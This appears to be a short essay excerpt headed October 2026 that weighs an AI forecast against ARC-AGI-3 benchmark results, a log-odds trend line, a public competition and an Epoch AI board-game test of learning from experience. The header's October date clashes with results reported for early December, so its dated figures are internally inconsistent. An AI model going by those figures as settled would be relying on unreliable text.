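| The logarithm of the score | October 2026 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the 99.9% on 3 September, ahead of all three lines. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best score in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, was still 81.2% in early December. Alberto's forecast had come true months early in one set-up and was still open in the other.

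The log-odds line would have given about 86% for early December, close to the standard result. But it would have given only about 30% for 3 September, when the standard score was already 62.7%. It is also easy to choose this line now that the results are known. Nobody appears to have published a fitted trend for ARC-AGI-3 in advance with a set-up, a threshold and an error range.

A third record comes from the foundation's public competition, whose winning programs can run without an internet connection. The best entry scored 72.56%, and no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

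Part of the rise may be specific to this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, the model improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

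Epoch AI's *Our latest benchmark suggests AI struggles to learn from experience* describes a test in which language models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. So far, the models have shown little sign of learning from earlier attempts. A forecast that AI would "learn new games as well as people do" could therefore have succeeded in September if judged on ARC-AGI-3 and still be failing if judged on Earthborne Rangers.
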